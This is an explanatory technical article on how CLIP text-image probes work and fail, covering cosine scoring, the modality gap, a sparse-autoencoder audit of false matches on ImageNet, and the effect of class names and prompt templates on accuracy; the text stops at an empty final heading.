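# Text-image probing in CLIP: how robust the probes are and how they fail

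## What a text-image probe is

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021. It turns images and pieces of text into vectors, lists of several hundred numbers, in one shared space, and it is trained to place an image near the texts that are likely to accompany it. A text-image probe is a phrase used to test an image in that space. To check whether a photograph shows a dog, one computes vectors for the photograph and the phrase "a photo of a dog", and measures how closely they point in the same direction. Nobody has to collect labelled dog pictures first, and one can test for something else by changing the phrase. People use such probes to sort photographs into classes, search image collections and label the internal parts of other networks.

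### How CLIP learns to match images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, built CLIP from two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder. Each ends in a linear projection, which multiplies by a learned matrix to produce a vector. This vector is the input's embedding, and it has the same number of dimensions for images and texts. For training, they collected 400 million image-text pairs from the internet by searching for texts that contained one of 500,000 queries, with up to 20,000 pairs per query.

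A training step takes a batch of N image-text pairs, embeds each image and text, and scores all N × N combinations. N of these are the original pairs, and the other N² − N are mismatches. The objective is to pick the right text for each image from the N texts, and the right image for each text from the N images. Training adjusts both encoders to score the original pairs higher and the mismatches lower. With N set to 32,768, each image has one correct text and 32,767 incorrect ones.

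The team first tried to predict each caption word for word. That model learned to recognise the classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, three times more slowly than a simpler one that predicted the caption's words but not their order. Replacing word prediction with matching made training a further four times more efficient. But matching rewards the model only for learning what it needs to pick the right caption out of the batch. A high score therefore means that the text would be a likely caption for the image, which is close to, but not the same as, the image showing what the text describes.

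Radford and colleagues tried two designs of image encoder, and their best model used a vision transformer. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) introduced this design, which cuts an image into square patches and processes them the way a language model processes words. ViT-L/14 is the "Large" size with patches of 14 × 14 pixels, so a 336 × 336 pixel image yields 24 × 24 = 576 patches. The encoder turns each patch into a vector and adds a learned vector for the patch's position. It also puts an extra vector, the class token, at the front of the sequence. The class token corresponds to no part of the image.

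Information then moves between positions through attention heads. For each position, a head computes weights over all positions and outputs a weighted sum of the information they hold. Each layer runs 12 heads in parallel in the Base size and 16 in the Large, each with different weights. By the last layer, the class token has gathered information from the whole image. CLIP keeps only that token, rescales it and projects it into the shared space, so a probe can detect only what this one vector contains. The text encoder, also a transformer, reads at most 76 tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps the final state of the end-of-text marker.

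### The score

Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025), in *From What to How*, who use the term "text-image probing", write the score of an image embedding x for a text embedding t as

$$y(x,t)=\frac{x\cdot t}{\|x\|\,\|t\|}$$

The numerator multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products. Dividing by the two lengths makes the result depend only on the vectors' directions. This result is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at a right angle, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

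Even good matches in CLIP have cosine similarities far below 1. In *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*, Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) measured an average distance of 1.18 between photographs and their captions in MS-COCO, a dataset of everyday scenes with human-written captions. For vectors of length 1, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 × cosine, so this corresponds to a cosine of about 0.30. A score of 0.28 can therefore be an ordinary match, and the scores of right and wrong phrases often differ by a few hundredths.

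### A linear classifier written in words

In zero-shot classification, someone writes one prompt per class, usually by putting the class name into a template such as "a photo of a ...", and assigns the image to the class whose prompt scores highest. (The choice of template affects the accuracy.) With K classes, the K text embeddings, each scaled to length 1, form the rows of a matrix W. Multiplying W by the scaled image embedding gives all K scores at once:

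$$s = Wx,\qquad \text{predicted class} = \arg\max_k s_k$$

A text-image probe is a linear classifier. A linear classifier has one weight vector per class, takes the dot product of each with the input, and usually adds a constant per class, called the bias. Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP's version has weight vectors of length 1 and no bias, and that the text encoder generates the weights from a description of each class.

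A trained linear classifier uses the same image embeddings and the same kind of rule as a text probe, but its weights are fitted to labeled example images. It can rely on anything that separates the classes in those examples, including a background that often appears with one class. A text probe gets its weights from a prompt, and these reflect whatever accompanied the prompt's words in the 400 million web captions used to train CLIP. On ImageNet, Dreyer and colleagues traced false matches to words with several meanings, compound nouns, text in the image and misleading visual cues.

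Radford and colleagues compared zero-shot classification, which uses only text prompts, with linear classifiers fitted on labelled images. Averaged over 20 datasets, zero-shot classification matched a linear classifier fitted on four images per class. On ImageNet it matched one fitted on sixteen. The estimated number of images per class needed to match the prompts varied widely between datasets, with a median of 5.4. It was 184 on the dataset most favourable to prompts, while on a set of flower species and a set of satellite images, a classifier fitted on one image per class beat the prompts.

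A phrase can work better than an example image. Radford and colleagues' explanation is that one photograph contains many things, and the image alone does not show which of them the label refers to. A phrase identifies it directly, at least when the phrase's meaning is clear.

When trained on all the available labels, though, linear classifiers scored 10 to 25 percentage points higher than text prompts on most datasets. Both methods apply a linear rule to the same image embeddings, so the embeddings already contained the information needed for those extra correct answers, and the prompts failed to pick it out. A trained linear classifier is the usual comparison for a text-image probe because it gives a rough upper limit on what better prompts could achieve.

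### Choosing a class, ranking images, naming a component

Zero-shot classification compares different phrases against one image, while image search scores many images against one phrase and either ranks them or accepts every image above some threshold. Researchers also use probes to label a component inside a network, such as a single neuron. They usually collect the images that activate the component most and look for the word that fits them best.

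These uses tolerate different errors. If blurring a photograph lowers its score by 0.05 for every phrase, its classification doesn't change, because the scores for all the competing prompts drop equally, but the photograph may fall below a search threshold that it should have passed. If one prompt scores high for nearly every image, some images will be wrongly assigned to its class, but ranking images by that prompt alone can still put them in the right order. High zero-shot accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a fixed threshold will work for a given phrase. The quality of a component label is also limited by the list of candidate words.

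The common measure for rankings is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true image scores above a randomly chosen false one. Suppose that for the phrase "a photo of a lighthouse", three lighthouse pictures score 0.31, 0.27 and 0.25, while a water tower scores 0.26 and a factory chimney 0.22. This gives 3 × 2 = 6 pairs of a true image and a false one. The lighthouse scores higher in every pair except the one that compares 0.25 with 0.26, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

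AUROC needs no threshold, so it is convenient for comparing probes, but it depends heavily on the false images in the test. If a cat scoring 0.15 and a bowl of soup scoring 0.12 replaced the tower and the chimney, the AUROC for the same phrase and lighthouses would rise to 1. The tower and the chimney are distractors, images that do not show the probed class but score high for it. Dreyer and colleagues therefore report separate AUROC values for distractors and for images of unrelated classes.

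### Why 98% is not certainty about the image

Software built on CLIP often displays probabilities instead of cosines. To get them, it multiplies each cosine by a scale that CLIP learned in training and then applies the softmax function. Softmax raises e to the power of each scaled cosine and divides by the sum of these powers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Radford and colleagues capped the scale at 100, which was also its final value.

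Say an image has a cosine of 0.28 with "a photo of a dog" and 0.24 with "a photo of a cat". Scaled, these become 28 and 24, and the probability of "dog" is

$$\frac{e^{28}}{e^{28}+e^{24}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-4}}\approx 0.98$$

The result depends only on the difference of 4, so a picture of a teapot with cosines of 0.18 and 0.14 would also come out as 98% dog. If a third prompt, "a photo of a wolf", is added to the first example and has a cosine of 0.29, the result becomes 73% wolf and 27% dog, even though the image is the same. If "dog" is the only prompt, every image comes out as 100% dog.

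The scale also affects the probability. At 50 instead of 100, the original two cosines would yield 88%. Training settled on 100 because it helped to pick one caption out of 32,768, which is a very different task from choosing between two prompts. The 98% is best read as meaning that the dog prompt fits much better if exactly one of the two prompts was the caption. It doesn't show whether either prompt is true of the image, and the softmax has no option for "neither" unless someone writes a prompt for it.

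### The modality gap

CLIP's image and text vectors occupy separate regions, even though training pulls captions towards their images. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) named this separation the modality gap in *Mind the Gap*. They embedded 5,000 image-caption pairs from MS-COCO and found no overlap between the two regions, whose centres were 0.82 apart on a sphere of radius 1. For vectors of length 1, half the squared distance between the centres equals the average difference in cosine between inputs of the same kind and inputs of different kinds. Two images, or two captions, therefore have a cosine about 0.34 higher on average than an image and a caption drawn at random. This largely explains why even correct captions score so low.

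The cause of the gap between image and text embeddings is still in dispute. Liang and colleagues observed that a network with random weights confines its outputs to a narrow cone, and that two encoders start with different cones. Contrastive training then keeps the cones apart. They trained one model from an ordinary start, where the gap went from 1.19 to 1.30, and another whose embeddings they had aligned beforehand, where it grew from 0.04 to 0.75, so the starting point clearly isn't the only cause. *It's Not a Modality Gap* (2024) reports a gap at the end of training even in an idealised setting without the causes proposed earlier, which would make contrastive training itself the cause. *Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2025) lists other candidates from the literature, including mismatched training pairs, insufficient training and a bias in the information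 that the training data contain.

For probing, the shape of the gap matters more than its origin. Zhang and colleagues found that the difference between image and text embeddings is close to one constant vector, and that the ways in which images differ from each other run at right angles to it. If that held exactly, one could split an image embedding into a part *u* perpendicular to the gap and an amount *a* along it, and a text embedding into *v* and *b* in the same way. For vectors of length 1 the score is then

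$$x\cdot t = u\cdot v + ab$$

When *a* is the same for all images and *b* is the same for all texts, the gap adds the same number to every score. This lowers the cosines but doesn't change the rankings.

Real embeddings only approximate this. In MS-COCO, the direction of the gap for class averages is close to that of the overall mean gap (a cosine of 0.94), but for individual image-caption pairs the cosine is 0.70. The argument is therefore stronger for what a class has in common than for a single image and its caption.

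Zhang and colleagues tested the consequences by fitting linear classifiers on one kind of embedding and applying them to the other, which they call cross-modal transfer. They proved that, under the idealised geometry, this works for a classifier fitted with a squared-error loss and a penalty on large weights. Every training image has the same component along the gap, so that component doesn't help separate the classes, and the fitted classifier gives that direction zero weight. An image and its caption differ only in that direction, so the classifier gives them the same output.

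The MS-COCO task in the experiments was to decide which of 80 kinds of object are present in an image. The metric was macro F1, which balances missed objects against false alarms and weights all 80 kinds equally. The ImageNet texts were made by inserting each of the 1,000 class names into each of 80 templates.

| Classifier fitted on | Tested on | MS-COCO, macro F1 | ImageNet, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
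| images | images | 67.9% | 70.9% |
| images | texts | 54.3% | 85.2% |
| texts | texts | 66.3% | 99.7% |
| texts | images | 48.3% | 49.5% |

A random classifier scores about 4% on the MS-COCO measure, so the probes keep much of their performance when transferred between images and text in either direction. The reported 96% agreement between predictions for an image and its caption is only 10 points above the random classifier's 86%. Subtracting the average image embedding from the images and the average text embedding from the texts raised the image-to-text result on MS-COCO from 54.3% to 61.7%, so the gap between image and text embeddings caused some of the loss.

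The last row is the closest to probing because its classifier is trained on text and tested on images. On ImageNet, the classifier separated the prompts almost without error but got half of the photographs wrong. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the templated texts, which vary too little to teach good boundaries between classes.

Closing the gap has improved accuracy only modestly and unevenly. When Liang and colleagues shifted the embeddings and kept the best setting for each of five tasks, accuracy rose by 0.1 to 2.4 percentage points, and some tasks did better with a larger gap. In *When Modality Gap Reduction Fails*, Sato, Kiyama and colleagues (2026) shifted image and text embeddings towards each other in steps on ten datasets. The gap shrank at every step, but average accuracy rose at first and then fell. Text embeddings lie at different distances along the gap direction, so the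 shift raises the scores of some class prompts more than others. At strong settings, a few classes received a disproportionate share of the predictions. Methods that reduce the gap by further training avoided most of this damage. For a given image, a correction helps only if it raises the right prompt's score relative to those of the other prompts, and the average distance between images and texts does not measure that.

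## An ImageNet audit that found 232 sets of false matches

Each photograph in ImageNet has one of 1,000 labels, so the dataset is convenient for finding false matches. One can score each class name against all the photographs and see which pictures of other things score as high as the real ones. Dreyer and colleagues also split each image embedding into parts to find the part that had raised the score, because a list of false matches doesn't explain them. A photograph of a building site, for example, might score high for "crane" because of the machine, the sky or the writing on a sign.

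### Splitting an embedding into components

The individual entries of CLIP's vectors rarely correspond to anything a person could name. A sparse autoencoder is a model trained to rewrite a vector as a sum of a few vectors from a large learned set, in the hope that each of these stands for one recognisable thing. Dreyer and colleagues trained theirs on the class token as it leaves the last transformer layer, just before CLIP rescales it and projects it into the shared space. If *h* is that vector, the autoencoder writes it as

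$$h=\sum_{j=1}^{30{,}000} a_j\,v_j+b+\varepsilon$$

This section calls the 30,000 vectors $v_j$ components. They have length 1 and are the same for every image. The activation $a_j$ measures how much of component $v_j$ the image contains, *b* is a constant vector, and *ε* is the part of *h* that the sum doesn't reproduce. For each image, the autoencoder keeps the 64 largest activations and sets the rest to zero. Without that limit, the decomposition would mean little, because there are far more components than entries in *h*, so many different sums would give the same vector.

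The training images came from ImageNet, and training aimed only to make the rebuilt vector resemble the original. Nobody specifies what each component should stand for, so one finds out by looking at the images that activate it most. *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that such training makes single units respond to one kind of thing much more consistently, and that the strictness of the limit and the number of components affect this most.

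Many components are still hard to interpret. For the ViT-L/14 model, Dreyer and colleagues kept the 17,455 components that were active on at least 20 images and measured how similar each one's top images were to each other. For most components, the similarity was low. It was higher for components with stronger activations (a correlation of 0.75), which helps an audit because those components are also more likely to affect a score.

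### How much a component adds to a score

An image can contain a lot of a component that has nothing to do with the phrase. The relevance of a component is the amount by which the image's score for the phrase would drop if its activation were zero. Computing this exactly takes a separate calculation for every component, so Dreyer and colleagues used the slope of the score instead:

$$R_j=y(x,t)-y(x,t)\big|_{a_j=0}\;\approx\; a_j\,\frac{\partial y(x,t)}{\partial a_j}$$

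This is the activation times the gradient of the cosine similarity. It would be exact if the score rose in a straight line with the activation. When a small constant in CLIP's rescaling step is ignored, the gradient works out to

$$R_j\approx c_j\,a_j\,\big[\cos(u_j,t)-y(x,t)\cos(u_j,x)\big]$$

where $u_j$ is the component's vector after rescaling and projection, and $c_j$ is a positive factor made up of vector lengths. The first term in the brackets measures how well the component matches the phrase. (On its own, this is the score of a method called Logit Lens.) The second term is there because cosine similarity ignores length: anything added to an embedding also turns it away from what it already contained.

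Suppose the photograph of a building site has a score of 0.25 for "crane". A component for lifting machines has a cosine of 0.20 with the phrase and 0.50 with the image. The bracket is 0.20 − 0.25 × 0.50 = 0.075, so the component raises the score. A component for blue sky has a cosine of 0.02 with the phrase and 0.40 with the image. The bracket is then 0.02 − 0.25 × 0.40 = −0.08, so this component lowers the score even though it matches the phrase very slightly.

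To check the approximation, Dreyer and colleagues took 50 images from each of 100 classes and deleted the ten most relevant components of each image one by one. The score fell much faster than when they deleted active components in random order, with an area under the curve of 16.8 compared with more than 25. Ranking the components by activation alone gave results in between. In the two largest models, the most active component sometimes contributed nothing to the score or lowered it.

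### The search

Dreyer and colleagues ran the search on one model, the Base-size ViT-B/16. It had five steps:

1. Take every fifth image of ImageNet's training set, which leaves about 200 per class. Use the full ImageNet label of each class as its prompt.
2. For each class, compute the relevance of every component on the true images, and record the mean $\mu_j$ and the standard deviation $\sigma_j$.
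3. Among the images of all other classes, keep those whose score for the prompt is above the mean score of the true images minus 1.5 standard deviations.
4. On these images, compute $z=(R_j-\mu_j)/\sigma_j$ for each component. Flag the component if *z* is above 3 and it has at least ten non-zero activations.
5. Inspect the flagged components by hand and turn the real failures into test sets.

In the crane example, suppose the class is the bird. The component for lifting machines has an average relevance of 0.001 on the true images, with a standard deviation of 0.004. On the building-site image its relevance is 0.030, so *z* is 7.25 and the search flags it. A component for long legs or grey feathers would not stand out in this way, because it is expected to be relevant to the prompt.

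The paper calls the images from the third step high-confidence samples, but the threshold they had to pass is fairly low. If the scores of the true images follow a normal distribution, about 93% of them lie above it, so an image can pass by scoring only as high as a weak example of the class. An image that passes may still be classified correctly. If the building site scored 0.25 for "crane" and 0.30 for its own label, zero-shot classification would get it right, but a search for cranes with a threshold of 0.24 would return it. The audit is therefore closer to a test of image search than to a count of classification errors.

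The threshold of 3 also needs some care. Dreyer and colleagues assume that relevance is roughly normally distributed or that there are enough images for the central limit theorem to apply. But that theorem concerns averages over many images, and each *z* here is for a single image. Relevance is also unlikely to be normal when only 64 of 30,000 components are active at a time. A component for lifting machines will be inactive on nearly every photograph of a bird, so its standard deviation there is close to zero and even a slight effect elsewhere produces a huge *z*. This is useful for finding odd components, but it means that a value above 3 is not as rare as it would be under a normal distribution. With 1,000 classes and 30,000 components, there are 30 million pairs to test, so the results depend heavily on the manual review. The paper reports how many cases remained after the review but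 not how many were flagged for it.

### What the search found

The final tally is 232 sets of images, each of which pairs a class prompt with a component that produces false matches for it. Words with several meanings account for 76 sets. "Crane" is the paper's own example, since it can mean the bird or the machine. Another 78 involve compound nouns such as "Egyptian cat", where part of the name can match an image without the whole name being true of it. Two thirds of the sets therefore come from the wording of class names. (A later section deals with why such names fail.)

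Writing in the image caused 21 of the 232 sets of false matches. In a separate inventory of CLIP ViT-L/14, Dreyer and colleagues found components that respond to writing, including captions, watermarks and the letter O or the digit 0.

The remaining 57 sets are spurious correlations, but the count is ambiguous. Dreyer and colleagues included 50 known cases from *Spurious Features Everywhere* (Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues, 2022), which studied ordinary image classifiers trained on ImageNet. Its examples include bird feeders classified as "hummingbird", graffiti as "freight car" and plants as "koala".

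It isn't clear whether the 57 contain these 50. The paper's description of the test sets says the spurious cases "include both" discovered and borrowed ones. In its figure of example sets, the borrowed cases have component numbers above 30,000, which no real component has, so they were evidently appended to the same list. This suggests they are part of the 57. But the paper also says the search itself revealed "over 220" cases, and if 50 of the 232 were borrowed, the search would have found only 182.

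If the 57 include the 50, the search found only seven spurious correlations for text probes, against 154 cases of ambiguous wording. Misleading backgrounds would then be a minor problem in this audit, at least among the errors the search can detect. Otherwise, the search found 57, and the benchmark has 107 spurious cases in all.

Under either reading, the counts are not error rates. One set may contain far more images than another, and the search could only find false matches among ImageNet's own photographs. If a class name has a second meaning that no other ImageNet class depicts, the search will not find a distractor for it. There is also no component to flag when an error is caused by something in the autoencoder's leftover *ε*.

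### Two AUROC values for each probe

Dreyer and colleagues then computed two AUROC values per case for each kind of probe. The "spurious AUC" compares the true images with the distractors in the set, and the "valid AUC" compares them with the other images outside the class. A probe for "crane" could have a valid AUC near 1, because most of ImageNet looks nothing like a crane of either kind, and still have a spurious AUC below 0.5 if images of the machines usually score higher than images of the birds. An ordinary benchmark would show only the valid AUC.

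They compared three ways of building the probe:

- The short prompt is the ImageNet label up to the first comma, for instance "timber wolf".
- The enriched prompt uses the whole label, "timber wolf, grey wolf, gray wolf, Canis lupus". It goes into three templates (the bare name, "a ..." and "an image of a ..."), and the probe is the average of the three text embeddings.
- The trained linear classifier uses no text at all. Dreyer and colleagues fitted it to image embeddings from ImageNet's test set, which has 50 images per class.

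The longer labels, which the paper calls "extended descriptions", are mostly lists of synonyms. They don't describe what the thing looks like, and a label without synonyms stays the same.

The seven CLIP models in the comparison were trained on public collections of captioned web images, and none were OpenAI's originals. Four were versions of ViT-B/32 with different training data, and the other three were ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and ViT-H/14 (H stands for "Huge").

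Text probes separated true images from spurious distractors better than the linear classifiers. They did clearly worse when names were ambiguous or when images contained writing. Larger models improved on both AUC measures, though even the largest still had these failures. Differences in training data could explain part of this improvement. ViT-B/16, ViT-L/14 and one of the ViT-B/32 models were all trained on DataComp-XL, so comparing these three is reasonably fair, but ViT-H/14 was trained on DFN-5B.

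### What longer prompts changed

The table gives the change in spurious AUC relative to the short prompt, with standard errors. A gain of 0.135 means that the true image scores higher than the distractor in 13 or 14 more of every 100 pairs.

| Kind of failure | Templates only | Full label only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words with several meanings | +0.020 ± 0.032 | +0.135 ± 0.028 | +0.151 ± 0.028 |
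| Compound nouns | −0.001 ± 0.022 | +0.060 ± 0.020 | +0.055 ± 0.021 |
| Writing in the image | +0.063 ± 0.033 | +0.068 ± 0.038 | +0.117 ± 0.033 |
| Spurious correlations | −0.002 ± 0.011 | −0.001 ± 0.011 | −0.005 ± 0.012 |

The gain is clearest for words with several meanings, and nearly all of it comes from the full label. A synonym can rule out the wrong meaning, but a template such as "an image of a ..." fits both equally well. Compound nouns gain less than half as much.

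The test may underestimate the gain from using the full label. The search used full labels as its prompts, so it found only ambiguity cases where the full label still produced false matches on ViT-B/16. The test therefore left out any case where the label's synonyms had completely solved the problem.

For writing in images, the effect of each change alone is less than two standard errors from zero, and only the two together give a clear improvement. Dreyer and colleagues suggest that a longer prompt dilutes the influence of a short written word, but they didn't test this explanation. In their table, words with several meanings gained more than writing did (0.151 against 0.117), although the main text describes enriched prompts as particularly helpful against writing. The 21 typographic sets are too few to rank the two with confidence.

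Neither change helped with spurious correlations, and the errors are small enough to rule out an effect of more than about 0.03 in either direction. This is to be expected, because if a bird feeder raises the score for "hummingbird", adding the bird's other names doesn't remove the feeder's influence.

Prompts that name the misleading cue seem to do better. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) describes a method that identifies the cues associated with each class, writes a prompt for each class-cue pair, and scores an image for each class by its best-matching prompt. This raised accuracy on the worst-performing group of images in every dataset tested. The lack of any gain in the table therefore applies to synonyms and generic templates, not to prompts in general.

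### Is the comparison with trained classifiers fair?

The audit found that text probes resist spurious cues better than linear classifiers but handle ambiguity worse. This is its most quotable result and also the one that depends most on how the test images were chosen.

The ambiguity and typography sets favor linear classifiers over text prompts because of how the images were selected. Every distractor was included because it scored high for a text prompt on ViT-B/16, and the selection did not use the linear classifiers. If two methods are equally accurate but make different mistakes, testing both on images where the first fails will make the second look much better, and the reverse would happen on images where the second fails.

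The borrowed spurious cases are biased in the opposite direction. Neuhaus and colleagues started with an image classifier trained on ImageNet and looked for features that raised its output for a class without being part of that class. Two people reviewed the candidates and agreed on 322 such features in 233 classes. For 100 of these features, the team collected 75 photographs each that showed the feature but not the class object, such as a feeder with no hummingbird. They accepted a photograph only if at least two of four ImageNet classifiers had assigned it to the wrong class. The collection was therefore selected for images that models trained on ImageNet labels misclassify, and nobody had checked whether text probes misclassify them too.

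The audit's linear classifiers work on CLIP's embeddings and differ from the four that Neuhaus and colleagues used, but they were also trained on ImageNet's photographs, in which the same things appear together. About 15% of the hummingbird training images show a whole bird feeder, and another 15% show part of one. Feeders therefore help predict the hummingbird label, so a classifier fitted on these images may give them some weight.

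So linear classifiers and text probes probably do differ, even apart from the selection effect. A linear classifier for "crane" is trained on pictures of the bird rather than on the word, so the word's other meaning can't affect it. A text probe, on the other hand, isn't fitted to ImageNet's particular mix of birds and feeders, although it may inherit similar pairings from web captions.

Neuhaus and colleagues also tested some cues on images that no model had filtered. They gathered ten images of bird feeders without hummingbirds, ten of Venice-like canals and buildings without gondolas, and ten of American flags without flagpoles. Their original classifier still labelled six of the feeder images "hummingbird", eight of the Venice-like images "gondola" and seven of the flag images "flagpole". The cues are therefore not just a product of how the photographs were selected, at least for this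 classifier, which was among the most susceptible in their tests.

Their larger comparison gives indirect support as well. They used a measure much like the spurious AUC, with the classifier's predicted probability as the score, and averaged it over the 100 classes. Most models trained on the roughly 21,000 classes of the full ImageNet collection lost some of their resistance after fine-tuning on the usual 1,000. One vision transformer, for example, fell from 0.931 to 0.917, though the two Swin transformers improved. A CLIP ViT-L/14 fine-tuned on ImageNet reached 0.912, well above the 0.630 of the original classifier and better than all the models trained on the 1,000 classes alone. But none of these models used a text prompt, so we can't tell from these figures how the same CLIP encoder would have done with one.

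The results may also depend on the size of the linear classifiers' training set. Fifty images per class is a small share of what ImageNet offers. A classifier fitted on all the training images might separate similar classes better, and it might rely more or less on accompanying cues.

A fairer test could also run the search from images that score high for the linear classifier, then pool the errors of both methods in the benchmark. Dreyer and colleagues already had the tools, because they applied their relevance score to a linear classifier in a study of melanoma detection. Until someone runs this test on ImageNet, the direction of the two differences is plausible, but their size reflects the test sets as much as the probes.

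### From one model to others

The search ran only on ViT-B/16, so the other models were tested on distractors selected for ViT-B/16's errors. This puts ViT-B/16 at a disadvantage and makes its exact place in the ranking unreliable. The ranking of the other models is less affected. When ViT-L/14 also gives high scores to the machines in the "crane" set, that is good evidence that the failure is not specific to ViT-B/16. But any errors that ViT-L/14 makes and ViT-B/16 does not are missing from the benchmark, which would make the larger model appear more robust than it is.

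Other studies have tested additional CLIP models, but on different images. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) tests 18 CLIP variants for reliance on spurious cues, using a new dataset that varies the visual factors in a controlled way. It uses this control because accuracy can drop on images with unusual backgrounds when a model confuses similar classes, as well as when it relies on the background. The same concern applies to part of this audit. Before the audit, *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* examined OpenAI's ViT-L/14 after fine-tuning on ImageNet and found spurious correlations, most of them previously unreported. A list of 107 cases, 50 of them borrowed, is therefore unlikely to cover all the cues such classifiers rely on.

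## Class names and prompt templates

The audit changed its prompts to see which false matches would go away. A broader test keeps a dataset's images fixed and changes only the wording, so any change in accuracy comes from the text. CLIP's developers ran the first such tests in 2021. Putting the class name into "a photo of a ..." instead of using it alone raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points. Web captions are rarely a single word, so a bare class name is an unusual input for the text encoder.

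The CLIP paper then used 80 templates, including "a photo of a big ..." and "a photo of a small ...", and averaged the 80 embeddings of each class into one vector. This prompt ensemble gained another 3.5 points. It adds almost no computation, because the averages are computed once and each image is then compared with a single vector per class. Across 36 datasets, better prompts gained almost 5 points on average, about as much as using a model with four times the computation and keeping the bare class names.

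CLIP did better on some datasets with templates written for them. For pet breeds, the developers added "a type of pet" after the name, and for satellite images they wrote "a satellite photo of a ...". Putting quotation marks around the string to be recognised helped with images of text or numbers.

### Better names gained more than better templates

*Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs* (Volkov, Kisel and colleagues, 2025) tested class names and prompt templates separately on ImageNet. Most of the results are for SigLIP 2, a 2025 model that has two encoders like CLIP but is trained with a loss that treats each image-text pair independently. The paper compared three sets of class names: the original ones from WordNet (the dictionary database behind ImageNet's classes), the set OpenAI wrote for CLIP, and a later revision of OpenAI's set.

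About 20% of ImageNet's labels have problems, so the paper also reports results on a cleaner subset. This subset contains 73% of the validation images and leaves out those whose labels annotators disagreed about.

| Prompt | Class names | All validation images | Cleaner subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| name alone | WordNet | 81.08% | 89.17% |
| name alone | OpenAI | 83.48% | 91.48% |
| name alone | revised | 83.38% | 91.38% |
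| "itap of a ..." | revised | 84.53% | 92.44% |
| "a photo of the large ..." | revised | 82.32% | 90.76% |
| "a origami ..." | revised | 79.94% | 88.13% |
| average of seven templates | OpenAI | 85.01% | 92.87% |
| average of seven templates | revised | 85.03% | 92.88% |

("Itap" is internet shorthand for "I took a picture".)

Replacing the WordNet names with OpenAI's raised accuracy by 2.4 points, and averaging seven templates added another 1.5. The gains on the cleaner subset are nearly the same, so wrong labels don't explain them. But there is no result for WordNet names with averaged templates. Averaging might make up for some of the bad names, in which case better names would add less than 2.4 points when templates are averaged. The later revision of the names made almost no difference. With averaged templates, it gained 0.02 points, or ten of the 50,000 validation images.

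Relying on a single template is risky, since five of the seven did worse than the bare class name. Their accuracies range from 79.94% to 84.53%, with a mean of about 82%, and the averaged embedding beat all of them.

The original CLIP is more sensitive to wording than the newer models. Switching from bare WordNet names to OpenAI's names with averaged templates raised its ViT-L/14 from 69.84% to 77.01%, a gain of 7.2 points. SigLIP 2 gained 3.9 points from the same change, and the other newer models gained between 2.8 and 4.3. The models differ in size, training data and training method, so we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences made the newer ones less sensitive.

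### The origami polecat

Averages over 1,000 classes hide some odd results for individual classes. For the class "polecat", the best template was "a origami ...", with an accuracy of 84%, even though ImageNet has no pictures of origami polecats. The next best template reached 52%.

Wrong labels explain the 84% accuracy better than the word "origami" does. Only 32% of the images in this class have the correct label, and Volkov and colleagues observed that unexpected templates tend to do well on classes with many wrong labels. The validation set has 50 images per class, so 84% is 42 images. If the 32% applies to the same images, only 16 of the 50 show a polecat. At least 26 of the 42 images counted as correct would then show something else, and the origami prompt would mainly have been better at matching wrong labels.

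Volkov and colleagues picked the best of eight templates for each class (the seven plus the bare name) and reached 89.96%, almost five percentage points above the best ensemble. They call this an oracle and present it as an upper bound. No one could expect this score on new images.

The oracle chose templates using the same validation images and labels it was tested on. With 50 images and a true accuracy of 80%, a measured accuracy has a standard error of 5.7 points. If eight equally good templates were tested on separate samples, the highest-scoring one would look about 8 points better than it is. The real templates are tested on the same images and often give the same answers, so the inflation is smaller, but choosing the highest-scoring template still inflates the result for every class. The oracle's score also counts agreement with wrong labels as correct, as with the polecats.

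Each template's accuracy comes from a classifier that uses that template for all 1,000 classes. If the oracle adds up the best result for each class, using it would also require knowing that an image belongs to the class "polecat" before choosing the origami classifier for it. A usable version would choose the templates on the training images, build one classifier from the chosen prompts, and test it on the validation images. That classifier would mix templates, which causes another problem.

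### Why a shared template should cancel

Suppose that a template adds the same vector *v* to the vector $c_k$ of every class name. For an image embedding *x*, the dot product with the prompt for class *k* is

$$x\cdot(c_k+v)=x\cdot c_k+x\cdot v$$

The last term doesn't depend on *k*, so it adds the same amount to every class's score. In this simple model, a shared template can't change how a single image is classified.

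In image search, however, a template can change the ranking, because *x·v* varies from image to image. Suppose a drawing of a lighthouse has a dot product of 0.24 with the name "lighthouse", and a photograph of a water tower has 0.22. If the template "a photo of a ..." adds 0.02 for the drawing and 0.05 for the photograph, the water tower ranks higher, with 0.27 against 0.26. A template can therefore lower a probe's AUROC without affecting zero-shot accuracy.

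Mixing templates breaks the cancellation in classification too. If "polecat" uses the origami template and the other classes use "a photo of a ...", the templates no longer add the same amount to every class's score, so an image of folded paper is more likely to be classified as "polecat".

Real prompts also break it when they share one template. One reason is normalisation. CLIP divides each prompt's vector by its length, so the score becomes

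$$\frac{x\cdot c_k+x\cdot v}{\|c_k+v\|}$$

and the length in the denominator depends on the class. Say that the name vectors and *v* all have length 1. Class A is at a right angle to the template, which gives a total length of √2 ≈ 1.41. Class B has a cosine of 0.28 with the template, so its total length is 1.6. An image has a dot product of 0.20 with A, 0.22 with B and 0.20 with the template. Without the template, B wins by 0.22 to 0.20. With it, A scores 0.40/1.41 ≈ 0.28 and B scores 0.42/1.6 ≈ 0.26, so A wins.

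The other reason is that the text encoder processes the prompt as a whole. The word "origami" means something different next to "crane" than next to "freight car", so the prompt's vector has another part, $e_k$, that depends on both the template and the name. The term $x\cdot e_k$ differs between classes, so it doesn't cancel. A good template can also help through this term, for instance by making clear that a name refers to a breed of pet.

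### How many answers a template changes

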